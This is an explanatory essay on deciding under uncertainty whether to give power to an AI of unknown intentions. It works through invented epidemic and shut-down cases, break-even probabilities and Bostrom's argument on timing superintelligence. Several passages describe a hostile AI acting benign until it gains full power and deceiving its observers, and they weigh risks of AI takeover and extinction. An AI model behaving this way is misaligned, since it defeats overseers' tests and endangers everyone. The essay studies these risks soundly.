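# Choosing between a certain disaster and a possible threat from an AI whose intentions are unknown

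## The choice and its parts

A group sometimes faces a grave harm that is nearly certain unless it acts, but the only effective action gives power to someone who might use it to do something worse. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and moral philosophy both bear on what the group should do. The problem is harder when the power goes to an artificial intelligence (AI) whose intentions nobody knows. In this case, the known catastrophe is the near-certain harm, and the uncertain threat is the harm the AI might cause.

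### The epidemic case

The epidemic case is an invented example of this choice. An epidemic will kill 20 million people, but an AI could stop it if given charge of laboratories and supply networks. Seven people must decide whether to refuse the AI's help, use the AI in a limited way, or give it full power. They do not know whether the AI is benign, meaning it will do what they hope, or hostile, meaning it will use its power against people. The table gives the deaths in millions.

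| Option | Benign AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Limited use | 8 | 30 |
| Hand over full power | 1 | 1,000 |

Refusal has the same figure in both columns because an AI without power can neither help nor hurt. Compared with refusal, handing over full power saves 19 million lives if the AI is benign and causes an extra 980 million deaths if it is hostile, for a total of 1,000 million, or roughly one in eight of the people now alive. Limited use isn't the best option in either column, but someone who takes both possibilities seriously may well prefer it to either extreme.

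### The shut-down case

In the shut-down case, which is also invented, the AI already runs the laboratories and supply networks, and only its work holds back the epidemic. Switching it off kills 20 million people for certain. Leaving it on kills 1 million if it is benign and 1,000 million if it is hostile. These death tolls are the same as those in the first and last rows of the table.

The shut-down case reverses the effects of acting and not acting. In the epidemic case, 20 million people die if the group does nothing, and acting makes a far larger disaster possible. In the shut-down case, doing nothing leaves that disaster possible, and the 20 million die only if somebody switches the AI off. A person who considers only the deaths must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who refuses the AI in the first must switch it off in the second. Many people would probably hesitate to do both. If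 so, they are considering more than the number of deaths. They may believe that causing deaths is worse than allowing them, or they may only prefer to leave things as they are.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

How the seven should reason depends a good deal on whether they can attach a trustworthy probability to the hostile column.

Under risk, the outcomes have known or well-supported probabilities. For example, a European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on a single number wins about one time in 37. Under ambiguity, a person can list the outcomes but cannot reliably give their probabilities. Someone who lends a ladder to a neighbour who moved in yesterday knows that the ladder will either come back or not, but has almost no basis for estimating how likely each is. Under ignorance, a person cannot even list all the outcomes. A couple buying a house for the next forty years cannot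 write down everything that might make them regret it, since some of those things do not exist yet.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, so ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty. For him, the difference depended on whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases with a known spread of outcomes. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn down but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, so it can treat the losses as a predictable cost. Nobody can form such a group when the situation is "in a high degree unique". The seven are in that position because nobody has given this much power to an AI often enough to know how frequently it leads to disaster.

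Knight conceded that his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no practical difference when a person looks at one decision entirely by itself, because people turn their opinion into odds anyway and feel about those odds as they would about any others. He found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating a decision as that isolated unless a whole fortune or a life was at stake. The epidemic case looks like his exception, since no later run of good decisions could make up for 1,000 million deaths. But Knight was describing how people behave, which doesn't make the odds they settle on any better founded.

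John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. In his sense, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was only slightly so, and the weather was moderately so. He saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a given copper price twenty years ahead, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that the need to act pushes practical people to behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. The seven will feel the same pressure, because they have to give an answer, and refusing is an answer too. The danger is that somebody suggests 5 per cent to start the discussion and the others come to treat it as a finding.

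One could object that people always act on some probability, which their choices reveal. This view rests on the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, a set of rules for consistent choice. Anyone who obeys them acts as though every event had a probability. Daniel Ellsberg answered with an example in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, and a second holds 50 of each. Drawing the colour one has bet on wins $100. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on the second urn than the first, whichever colour they are betting on.

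No probability *r* of drawing red from the undisclosed urn is consistent with those choices. Preferring the second urn for red implies that *r* is less than one half, but preferring it for black implies that 1 − *r* is less than one half, so that *r* is more than one half. Ellsberg's evidence was informal (he spoke of "absolutely nonexperimental conditions"). He reported that some people corrected their choices when they saw the conflict, while others kept theirs after thinking it over, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, surveys the experimental and theoretical literature that grew out of the article.

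The urn choices show that a person can deliberately treat a poorly supported probability differently from a well-supported one, though they don't prove that people ought to. Ellsberg attributed the difference to the quality of the information behind the odds, meaning its amount, type, reliability and consistency. Ambiguity in this sense comes in degrees, and it can be high even when information is plentiful. For example, the seven might have thousands of pages on the AI and a dozen experts who contradict one another. Each of the seven could still form a best guess while admitting that several quite different guesses were about as reasonable.

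The line between risk and ambiguity is also less sharp in practice than the definitions suggest. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that probabilities are clearly known only in textbook cases, with dice or coins that everyone supposes to be fair. On his account, people who say they are deciding under risk have chosen to simplify. Sometimes this does little harm, but with the AI it could hide most of what the group needs to worry about.

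Ignorance is worse again. Zeckhauser (2010), in *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, uses the word for situations in which people do not know even what the possible future states of the world are, and therefore cannot sensibly assign probabilities to them. One of his examples is AIDS. When the United States had recorded only 31 deaths from it, he writes, no one would have predicted a worldwide epidemic that killed tens of millions. (Usage varies: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "decision under ignorance" sometimes means only that no probabilistic information is available, which is the extreme end of ambiguity.)

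The epidemic case deliberately leaves out ignorance, meaning possibilities that nobody has thought of, by limiting its table to two columns. A real group should suspect that a column is missing. For example, an AI that means well but wrecks the food supply by mistake fits neither column. Once somebody thinks of this possibility, the group can add a column for it, and it is no longer a case of ignorance.

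### Worst case and break-even probability

An option's worst case is the worst outcome that the group treats as possible for it. In the epidemic case, these are 20 million deaths for refusing, 30 million for limited use and 1,000 million for handing over full power. The group can identify worst cases without probabilities, which makes them attractive under ambiguity. Some decision rules, such as maximin (pick the option whose worst case is least bad), use only worst cases. But worst cases depend on which possibilities the group lists, so adding or removing a column may change them.

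The break-even probability is the probability of a hostile AI at which two options have the same expected harm. To get the expected harm of an option, one multiplies the deaths in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is hostile. In millions of deaths:

- Refusing: 20, whatever *p* is.
- Handing over full power: 1 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000 × *p* = 1 + 999*p*.

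The two expected harms are equal when 1 + 999*p* = 20, so *p* = 19/999, or about 1.9 per cent. Handing over has the lower expected harm if *p* is below that threshold, and refusing does if *p* is above it. The same threshold applies to the choice between leaving the AI on and switching it off in the shut-down case.

The 1.9 per cent threshold comes entirely from the deaths in the table and does not estimate how likely the AI is to be hostile. It is useful because the group probably cannot say what that probability is, but may be able to say whether it is above or below 1.9 per cent. Suppose the advisers can agree only that it lies somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent. That range is too wide for most purposes, but all of it is above the threshold, so refusing leads to fewer expected deaths than handing over. If they can say only that it lies between 0.5 and 10 per cent, the range extends both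 below and above the threshold, and the comparison cannot show which option leads to fewer expected deaths.

The threshold comes from comparing only the two extremes. At a 1.9 per cent chance of hostility, limited use has an expected toll of about 8.4 million, far below the 20 million of either extreme. The threshold also depends on counting 1,000 million deaths as exactly fifty times as bad as 20 million. Someone who thinks the larger disaster would do further damage, for instance by breaking the institutions people would need to recover, should set the threshold lower.

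### Three unknowns

The phrase "we don't know how dangerous the AI is" runs together several things that the group may not know. One is what the AI wants. Another is what it can do. A third, which has nothing to do with the AI, is how bad inaction will be. It helps to see where each of them enters the calculation. Write *R* for the deaths if the group refuses, *B* for the deaths if it hands over power to a benign AI, and *H* for the deaths if it hands over power to a hostile one. The break-even probability is then

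*p*\* = (*R* − *B*) / (*H* − *B*).

The AI's intentions determine which column the group is in, so evidence about them bears on *p*, the chance of hostility that the group compares with the threshold. The AI's abilities affect the threshold itself. If a hostile AI turned out to be clumsy, it would do less damage, so *H* would fall and the group could tolerate a higher chance of hostility. If a benign AI were not up to the job, *B* would stay high and the group should tolerate a lower chance. *H* and *B* are linked, because a benign AI would stop an epidemic using much the same mastery of laboratories that a hostile one would turn against people. Proof of great ability would therefore lower *B* but raise *H*. The threshold also depends on *R*, the harm of inaction, and drops if the epidemic would kill fewer people than the group believes.

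Separating the unknowns also helps identify what people disagree about. Two of the seven might both call the AI too dangerous, one because she distrusts its aims and the other because he thinks any system with such access could do terrible damage. Reassurance about its aims would ease her concern more than his.

These unknowns fit fairly well into a classification that Nordström (2021) takes from Hansson in *AI under great uncertainty*, a paper on the use of AI by public bodies. Uncertainty about how bad the epidemic will be is mostly "factual", meaning it concerns states of the world. Uncertainty about the AI's abilities is "possibilistic", meaning it concerns what is or will be possible. Uncertainty about the AI's aims is "interactional", meaning it concerns dealings with other agents. The classification matters because the remedies differ. Nordström notes that more information may resolve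 a factual uncertainty, but facts about the world will not necessarily reduce a possibilistic one.

### Why intentions differ from facts of nature

Ellsberg listed "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" among the things likely to seem ambiguous, along with the results of research and development. But an opponent raises difficulties that a research programme does not, as a small change to his urn experiment shows. He remarked that a subject could always ask whether the experimenter had rigged the urn. Suppose the experimenter wants to keep his $100 and fills the urn with undisclosed contents only after hearing the bet. If the subject bets on red, he puts in 100 black balls, and if she bets on black, he puts in 100 red ones, so she loses either way. A better estimate of the proportion of red balls could not have protected her, because the urn was empty until she bet.

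The table in the epidemic case assumes that the AI is either benign or hostile, whichever row the group picks. With a real agent, the choice of row might affect the column. An AI might cooperate while its access was limited and turn on people only once full power made success possible. Or it might have meant no harm until the group tried to restrain it. The *p* in the break-even calculation should therefore be the probability of hostile conduct *given that the group hands over full power*, which may be quite different from the probability given limited use. A virus may also respond, by evolving resistance to a drug, but it cannot foresee the group's plan and prepare for it.

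Unlike a virus, an agent can also deceive the people observing it. A hostile AI that understood its situation would have strong reason to act like a benign one until it had the power it wanted, which weakens any test that relies on observing good behavior.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew a similar contrast in a 1950 passage that appears in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*. He asked whether the scientist's enemy is a Manichaean devil, a force opposed to order, or an Augustinian one, the mere absence of order. The epidemic is the second kind. The seven do not know which kind the AI is, or whether it is a devil at all, and they have to choose how to investigate it before they find out. If they wrongly assume it is an opponent, they may mistake ordinary malfunctions for concealment and refuse help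 that would have saved 19 million people. They could also make the opposite mistake of studying the AI as they would study the virus and taking its good behaviour at face value.

Because an agent can respond, the group can make it an offer or explain itself to it, which it can't do with nature. But predicting how an agent will respond to an offer is a separate skill. Knight distinguished the ability to read human nature and forecast what other people will do from scientific judgement about natural phenomena, and thought that people differ widely in that ability. An excellent epidemiologist may be a poor judge of character, and even a good judge of character has learned the skill from dealing with human beings, whose motives an AI may not share.

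## How certain is the harm of doing nothing?

In the epidemic case, 20 million people will die, by stipulation, if the AI is refused. In a real case, someone has to argue that doing nothing will be disastrous and that the AI would prevent the disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The disaster he has in mind is ordinary death, which will kill nearly everyone now alive within a few decades, and his remedy is superintelligence, roughly an AI whose abilities far exceed humans'. He doesn't define the term exactly because he thinks the argument doesn't depend on it. The paper shocked some readers because Bostrom had spent much of his career warning that such an AI might wipe out humanity.

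### The surgery argument

Bostrom compares humanity's choice of whether to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying during surgery, but also a good chance of many healthy years. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which opponents sometimes use and in which a healthy player risks death for very little.

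On this view, humanity already has the fatal condition. Bostrom puts the toll of disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year. The 20 million deaths in the epidemic case equal a little under four months of deaths at that rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

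His argument has roughly these premises:

1. If nothing changes, people now alive have about 40 years left on average.
2. A superintelligence that does what its makers hope could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people would live far longer.
3. Nothing else will extend their lives that much in time.
4. Launching the superintelligence might kill everyone.
5. The best choice is the one that gives people now alive the most expected years of life, weighted by how good those years are.

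If all five hold, people should accept some risk of extinction, and the only question is how much. The premise that nothing else will help is implicit in Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching immediately with never launching. He adopts the last premise to see what follows from it, not as a complete account of ethics.

### The go/no-go model

Let *x* be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Bostrom gets the figure of 40 remaining years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. For life after a successful launch, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, or about 0.07 per cent. Someone who faced that chance every year could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. Launching therefore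 raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The general version uses four more symbols. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. When this chance is constant, the expected number of remaining years is 1 divided by it, so here *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Never launching gives each person *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-weighted years, while launching gives (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The second amount is larger when

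*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which launching still raises quality-weighted life expectancy.

| Years expected after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row covers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to treat. Even then, the limit is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

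Bostrom's limit is a break-even probability, like the 1.9 per cent in the epidemic case. Harm here is the number of years of life lost per person, compared with the best outcome of 1,400 years. Each person loses no years with success, 1,360 with refusal and 1,400 with extinction, so the formula (*R* − *B*)/(*H* − *B*) gives 1,360/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. The two thresholds are so far apart because a hostile AI in the epidemic case kills fifty times as many people as refusal does, whereas in Bostrom's model extinction is barely worse than refusal, since people lose nearly all the years they might have had either way. Anyone who finds the 97 per cent figure absurd probably rejects this near-equality, and each of the objections below is in some way an argument against it.

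### What the 97 per cent figure means

The figure is a limit on the tolerable risk of extinction, not an estimate of how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone. Bostrom thinks a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, might well leave some people alive. The tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be higher still, "plausibly as high as 100%" on his assumptions.

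It is less clear how much he concludes from the model. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own" support any particular policy, and his later models, which allow for delay and safety tests, often favour a short pause before full deployment. But he also writes, unconditionally, that surgery is the appropriate analogy. In one version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum version he calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" seems right, because the result depends so much on the assumptions.

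One footnote led to an exchange on the forum. Bostrom says there that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. Suppose launching were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so launching is the better choice under the model. This massacre is equivalent in the model to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the massacre abhorrent. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the massacre could have children. It is therefore hard to reject the massacre and accept the gamble.

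Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the gains are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes match. He also noted that random selection gives everyone the same chance but leaves them with very unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

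His first answer is correct, but it makes the 97 per cent figure much less useful to anyone deciding whether to launch. The appeal to allowing progress is doubtful because somebody has to launch the superintelligence, which seems more like doing something than allowing it. The egalitarian point identifies a real difference between the two cases, but it counts in favour of the outcome in which nobody survives, which few people would choose for the sake of equality.

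### Whose lives count

The heart patient will die without surgery, but humanity will not die out just because everyone now alive eventually does, since they will leave children and grandchildren. Bostrom's comparison depends on setting this aside. He does so openly by adopting a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who already exist and gives no weight to people whose existence depends on what we do now.

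Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. The paper's model supports his objection, since it would have set the limit on acceptable risk at 98.6 per cent for a generation with only 20 years left on average. If that generation had taken the gamble, the people now weighing the argument would almost certainly not exist. Bostrom had already told another commenter that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible moral theory has some influence. He replied to Habryka that governments come closer to benefiting existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

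In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of this defence. He calls Bostrom's statement of the restriction "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. Häggström insists that thinkers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the analysis they postpone may come too late. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

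Whether most people share the person-affecting view is partly an empirical question. Another participant in the forum discussion cited falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as signs that people care little about distant generations. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone alive is happy. He expected almost any politician to call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now living had a happy life.

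Habryka's distinction matters because even a limited concern for the future changes the result a good deal. Let *F* be the extra loss from extinction beyond the deaths themselves, measured in years of life per person now alive. Launching is then better only if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *xF* > 40, so the limit becomes

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

If *F* is zero, the limit is 97 per cent. If all future generations together matter only as much as the extended lives of the present generation, *F* is 1,400 and the limit drops to about 49 per cent. If they matter a hundred times as much, the limit is just under 1 per cent.

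These figures assume that humanity is safe from extinction if it refuses, which Bostrom denies. He expects other powerful technologies to raise the danger, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence (one with the aims its makers intended) could help avoid wars and counter engineered diseases. Someone who gives future generations enormous weight would then mainly compare the chance of extinction from launching the AI with the chance of extinction from other causes if it isn't launched. Such a person might still launch, but would usually want to wait if waiting made the launch safer. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified from this perspective if they reduced the risk of extinction.

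The tolerable risk is much lower in an earlier model. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching an advanced AI against the background danger that accumulates while people wait. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles. Different assumptions explain some of the gap between a few per cent and 97 per cent, but the choice of whose lives to count probably explains much of it.

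A contrary argument is that *F* is small for a different reason. If AI replaced humanity, the future might still contain vast numbers of minds with rich and happy lives. Someone who values the future for the good lives in it, whoever lives them, would not then see human extinction as an astronomical loss. The deaths of everyone now alive would still be terrible, but far less so than losing all future value. Häggström calls people who go further and favour replacing humans with AIs "AI successionists", and he notes that Bostrom does not take their side.

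The argument depends on at least two doubtful claims: that the successors would have experiences at all, and that their lives would be good. A galaxy full of machines that feel nothing would contain no happy lives, and good lives are far from assured if the successors descend from an AI that killed its makers. Even if both claims were true, a person who values human culture or human descendants in particular could reject the argument. Nor does the argument answer the objection that the gamble kills people who exist now, and the person-affecting model already counts those deaths in full. At most, the argument removes the extra loss *F*, or makes *F* negative for those who think the successors would live better lives than humans would have.

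### What people want from their lives

The go/no-go model treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as one of 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way. He imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles the rest of a person's life and tails means immediate death. Someone who simply adds up years would be indifferent, and would take the bet if heads brought one extra year. Few people would take it. Bostrom therefore builds a model in which extra years count for less as life gets longer. This makes him somewhat more cautious but does not change the general pattern.

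Impatience makes a bigger difference. Suppose people care 3 per cent less about each successive year simply because it is later, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate. In his formulas, this is the same as adding 0.03 to both yearly chances of dying. The limit for launching now rather than never is then 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or about 44 per cent. That is less than half the 97 per cent limit, which applies only to people who care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the limit for impatient people rises to about 72 per cent.

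Years of life may also be the wrong thing to count. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had partly anticipated the point about children. People who love their children may want a later launch, because the young have more time to wait, but he thinks this is roughly offset by people wanting an earlier launch for their parents' sake. On understanding the world, he suggested that AI could help by explaining it better. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis he had not yet written. That wish seems the most important of the three, because the people who hold it are alive now, and a theory that counts only existing people still has to count what they want for others.

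Häggström makes the same objection with a thought experiment. He imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most of them to dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He rejects as paternalism the reply that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. He finds such paternalism especially hard to accept when the supposed favour comes with a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström's prediction is only a guess about what people would say, and first reactions to strange questions can be unreliable. But a model meant to serve people's interests needs some evidence that they would recognise those interests as their own.

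The model also leaves out the possibility of a life worse than death. One forum commenter worried that a superintelligence might bring this about, for instance by helping a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another answered that nobody would need human labour once machines did everything better, but admitted this would not prevent cruelty for its own sake. If the bad outcome were 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good, the limit would be about 49 per cent even with no concern for future generations. The table for the epidemic case has a similar gap because it counts only deaths.

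### Whether anything else could help

Surgery is a reasonable gamble only if no safer treatment will arrive in time. One commenter used Bostrom's reasoning to argue for cryonics, which preserves people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryonics might well fail, but it gives people who would otherwise stay dead a small chance of revival without risking everyone else's lives.

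Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or better still in medicine that slows ageing, would be a reason to launch later. He thought there was a fair chance that existing preservation methods already work, and that the main obstacle was how few people choose them. Treatments for ageing would be easier to spread, but progress on them has been slow. He added that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

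In the go/no-go formula, another remedy raises the number of years people can expect without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine raised it from 40 to 120, the limit would be about 91 per cent, and if it raised it to 700, the limit would be 50 per cent. A modest improvement in medicine would therefore weaken the argument only a little, but a breakthrough would weaken it a great deal. Bostrom assumes such a breakthrough in one of his later models, and waiting longer becomes worthwhile, but he does not estimate how likely one is. An estimate would strengthen his argument, because a reader who thought a breakthrough fairly likely within 20 years would have much less reason to hurry.

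The seven people in the epidemic case face the same issue on a smaller scale. The 20 million deaths should be the toll after the group has tried vaccines, quarantine and every other measure that doesn't involve the AI. A toll calculated by assuming that people do nothing exaggerates the harm of refusing.

### Certain harm and uncertain rescue

Even when a harm is certain, a proposed remedy may not prevent it. Nearly everyone now alive will almost certainly die within the next century if nothing changes, but we can't infer from this whether a superintelligence would save them. Similarly, the 170,000 deaths a day are the toll of the condition, and the harm of refusing treatment is only the part of that toll that the treatment would have prevented. Surgeons have performed the heart patient's operation many times and know roughly how often it works. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence,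 which is the problem Knight described with situations that belong to no group of similar cases.

In the epidemic case, the table gives a toll of 1 million for handing over full power to a benign AI. This assumes that good intentions are enough. Suppose instead that a benign AI stops the epidemic only 60 per cent of the time, and that 20 million people die when it fails. The expected toll with a benign AI is then

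0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 million.

The break-even probability falls from 1.9 per cent to (20 − 8.6)/(1,000 − 8.6), or about 1.15 per cent. Although the epidemic is as deadly and certain as before, and a hostile AI is no more dangerous, the group should accept less risk of hostility because handing over power would now save fewer lives on average.

Bostrom's own result is much less sensitive to the same change. If a superintelligence that spares humanity has only a 60 per cent chance of delivering the 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves people with their 40, a successful launch is worth 856 years on average instead of 1,400. The limit drops only from 97 to about 95 per cent. Even with a 10 per cent chance of delivering, it is still about 77 per cent, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40 that even a small chance of gaining them justifies a large risk. The seven could lose far more lives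 than they could save, so they can tolerate only a small risk of hostility, and that limit shrinks almost in proportion to the chance of rescue.

The break-even probability also depends on why the rescue might fail. The figure of 1.15 per cent assumes that whatever stops a benign AI from succeeding would not hinder a hostile one, as when frightened people refuse a vaccine the AI designed. If the AI is simply less capable than the group hoped, a hostile one might fail just as often. Suppose a hostile AI also succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, and its failures leave just the 20 million deaths from the epidemic. The expected toll with a hostile AI is then 608 million, and the break-even probability is (20 − 8.6)/(608 − 8.6), which is 1.9 per cent again. To decide whether the risk of failure should make them more cautious, the seven therefore need to know whether the same obstacle would also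 stop a hostile AI.

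## Rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

The seven people in the epidemic case know the death toll in each cell of their table but have no reliable estimate of the chance that the AI is hostile. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. Some still require a single probability, some require none, and one requires only a range. The table gives each option's score under five of these rules, in millions of deaths, so lower scores are better.

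| Rule | Refuse | Limited use | Hand over full power | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, with a 5% chance of hostility | 20 | 9.1 | 51.0 | Limited use |
| Equal probabilities | 20 | 19 | 500.5 | Limited use |
| Maximin | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | 19 | 10 | 980 | Limited use |
| Maxmin expected utility, with a 0.1–30% chance of hostility | 20 | 14.6 | 300.7 | Limited use |

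### Expected deaths

Under expected-harm reasoning, the group chooses the option with the fewest expected deaths. Comparing refusal with full power gave a break-even probability of 1.9 per cent, but two other thresholds matter more once limited use is available. The expected toll of limited use, in millions, is 8(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, or 8 + 22*p*. This equals the toll of full power, 1 + 999*p*, when *p* is 7/977, or about 0.72 per cent. It equals the 20 million deaths from refusal when *p* is 12/22, or about 54.5 per cent. The group should therefore hand over full power if *p* is below 0.72 per cent, refuse if it is above 54.5 per cent, and choose limited use in between.

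These thresholds help a group that cannot estimate *p* well. An adviser who puts it at 2 per cent and another who puts it at 50 per cent disagree about the AI, but both should recommend limited use. The thresholds help less when *p* is very small. At 0.5 per cent, full power has an expected toll of about 6.0 million deaths and limited use about 8.1 million, so the group should accept one chance in 200 of a billion deaths. At 1 per cent, limited use has the lower expected toll. Nobody could reliably tell these two probabilities apart for an AI that has never held such power.

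Under the principle of insufficient reason, people treat possibilities as equally likely when they see no reason to think one likelier than another. With a 50 per cent chance of hostility, limited use has an expected toll of 19 million deaths, slightly fewer than refusal. But suppose someone splits the hostile possibility into an AI that would attack at once and one that would wait before attacking, with the same death tolls. Each of the three possibilities now has a probability of one third, so the chance of hostility rises to two thirds. The expected toll of limited use is then about 22.7 million, and the group should refuse, even though nothing about the AI has changed. The principle works for dice because the six sides give an obvious way to divide up the possibilities, but the seven have no obvious way to divide theirs.

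### Rules without probabilities

Under maximin, the group compares only the worst cases, which are 20 million, 30 million and 1 billion deaths, and refuses. It does not count the lives that a benign AI would save.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that the principle leads to absurd decisions. A variant of the epidemic case illustrates this. Suppose limited use would save everybody if the AI were benign but kill 20 million and one people if it were hostile. A group that followed maximin would refuse, letting 20 million people die to avoid the possibility of one more death, even if it thought the chance of hostility was one in a million.

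Defenders of maximin, including the philosopher John Rawls, reply that they recommend it only under special conditions, one of which is that people have little basis for judging probabilities. The seven may not meet that condition. Ellsberg thought complete ignorance of probabilities was rare or non-existent, and pointed out that a person who uses maximin alone ignores even the probability judgements that evidence supports.

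Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, takes account of missed opportunities as well as disasters. An option's regret is how many more people die under it than under the best option for that kind of AI. If the AI is benign, the best option is full power, with 1 million deaths, so the regrets are 19 million for refusing, 7 million for limited use and zero for full power. If the AI is hostile, the best option is refusing, and the regrets are zero, 10 million and 980 million. The group picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 19 million for refusing, 10 million for limited use and 980 million for full power, so the group chooses limited use.

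Oddly, under this rule an option that nobody takes can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a deal with the AI that would leave 25 million people dead if it were benign but only 5 million if it were hostile. The lowest possible toll with a hostile AI is now 5 million, so the regret of limited use if the AI is hostile rises from 10 to 25 million. The largest regrets are now 19 million for refusal, 25 million for limited use, 24 million for the deal and 995 million for full power. The group therefore switches from limited use to refusal, although it rejected the deal and learned nothing about the AI. Ellsberg noted that people who minimise regret give up a consistent ranking of their options, which is one of Savage's axioms.

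The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, limited use scores 8 + 22*w* and full power scores 1 + 999*w*. These are the formulas for expected deaths with *w* in place of *p*, because a hostile AI is the worst case for both options. The thresholds are therefore the same, at 0.72 and 54.5 per cent. But *w* measures how pessimistic the group chooses to be, not how likely the AI is to be hostile. Under this rule, a group that discovered the AI was almost certainly benign would have no reason to change its decision. Maximin has the same defect, since it is Hurwicz's rule with all the weight on the worst case.

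### Using a range of probabilities

The seven may be unable to agree on a single probability but still be confident that it lies within certain limits. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out a rule for this situation, which they published in a journal in 1989. A person using it works out an option's expected utility (its average value, weighted by probability) under every probability she considers possible, and keeps the lowest result. She then chooses the option for which this lowest result is highest. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

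min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)],

where *C* is the set of probabilities she considers possible, *u* is the utility of an outcome and E*ₚ* is the average under the probability *P*.

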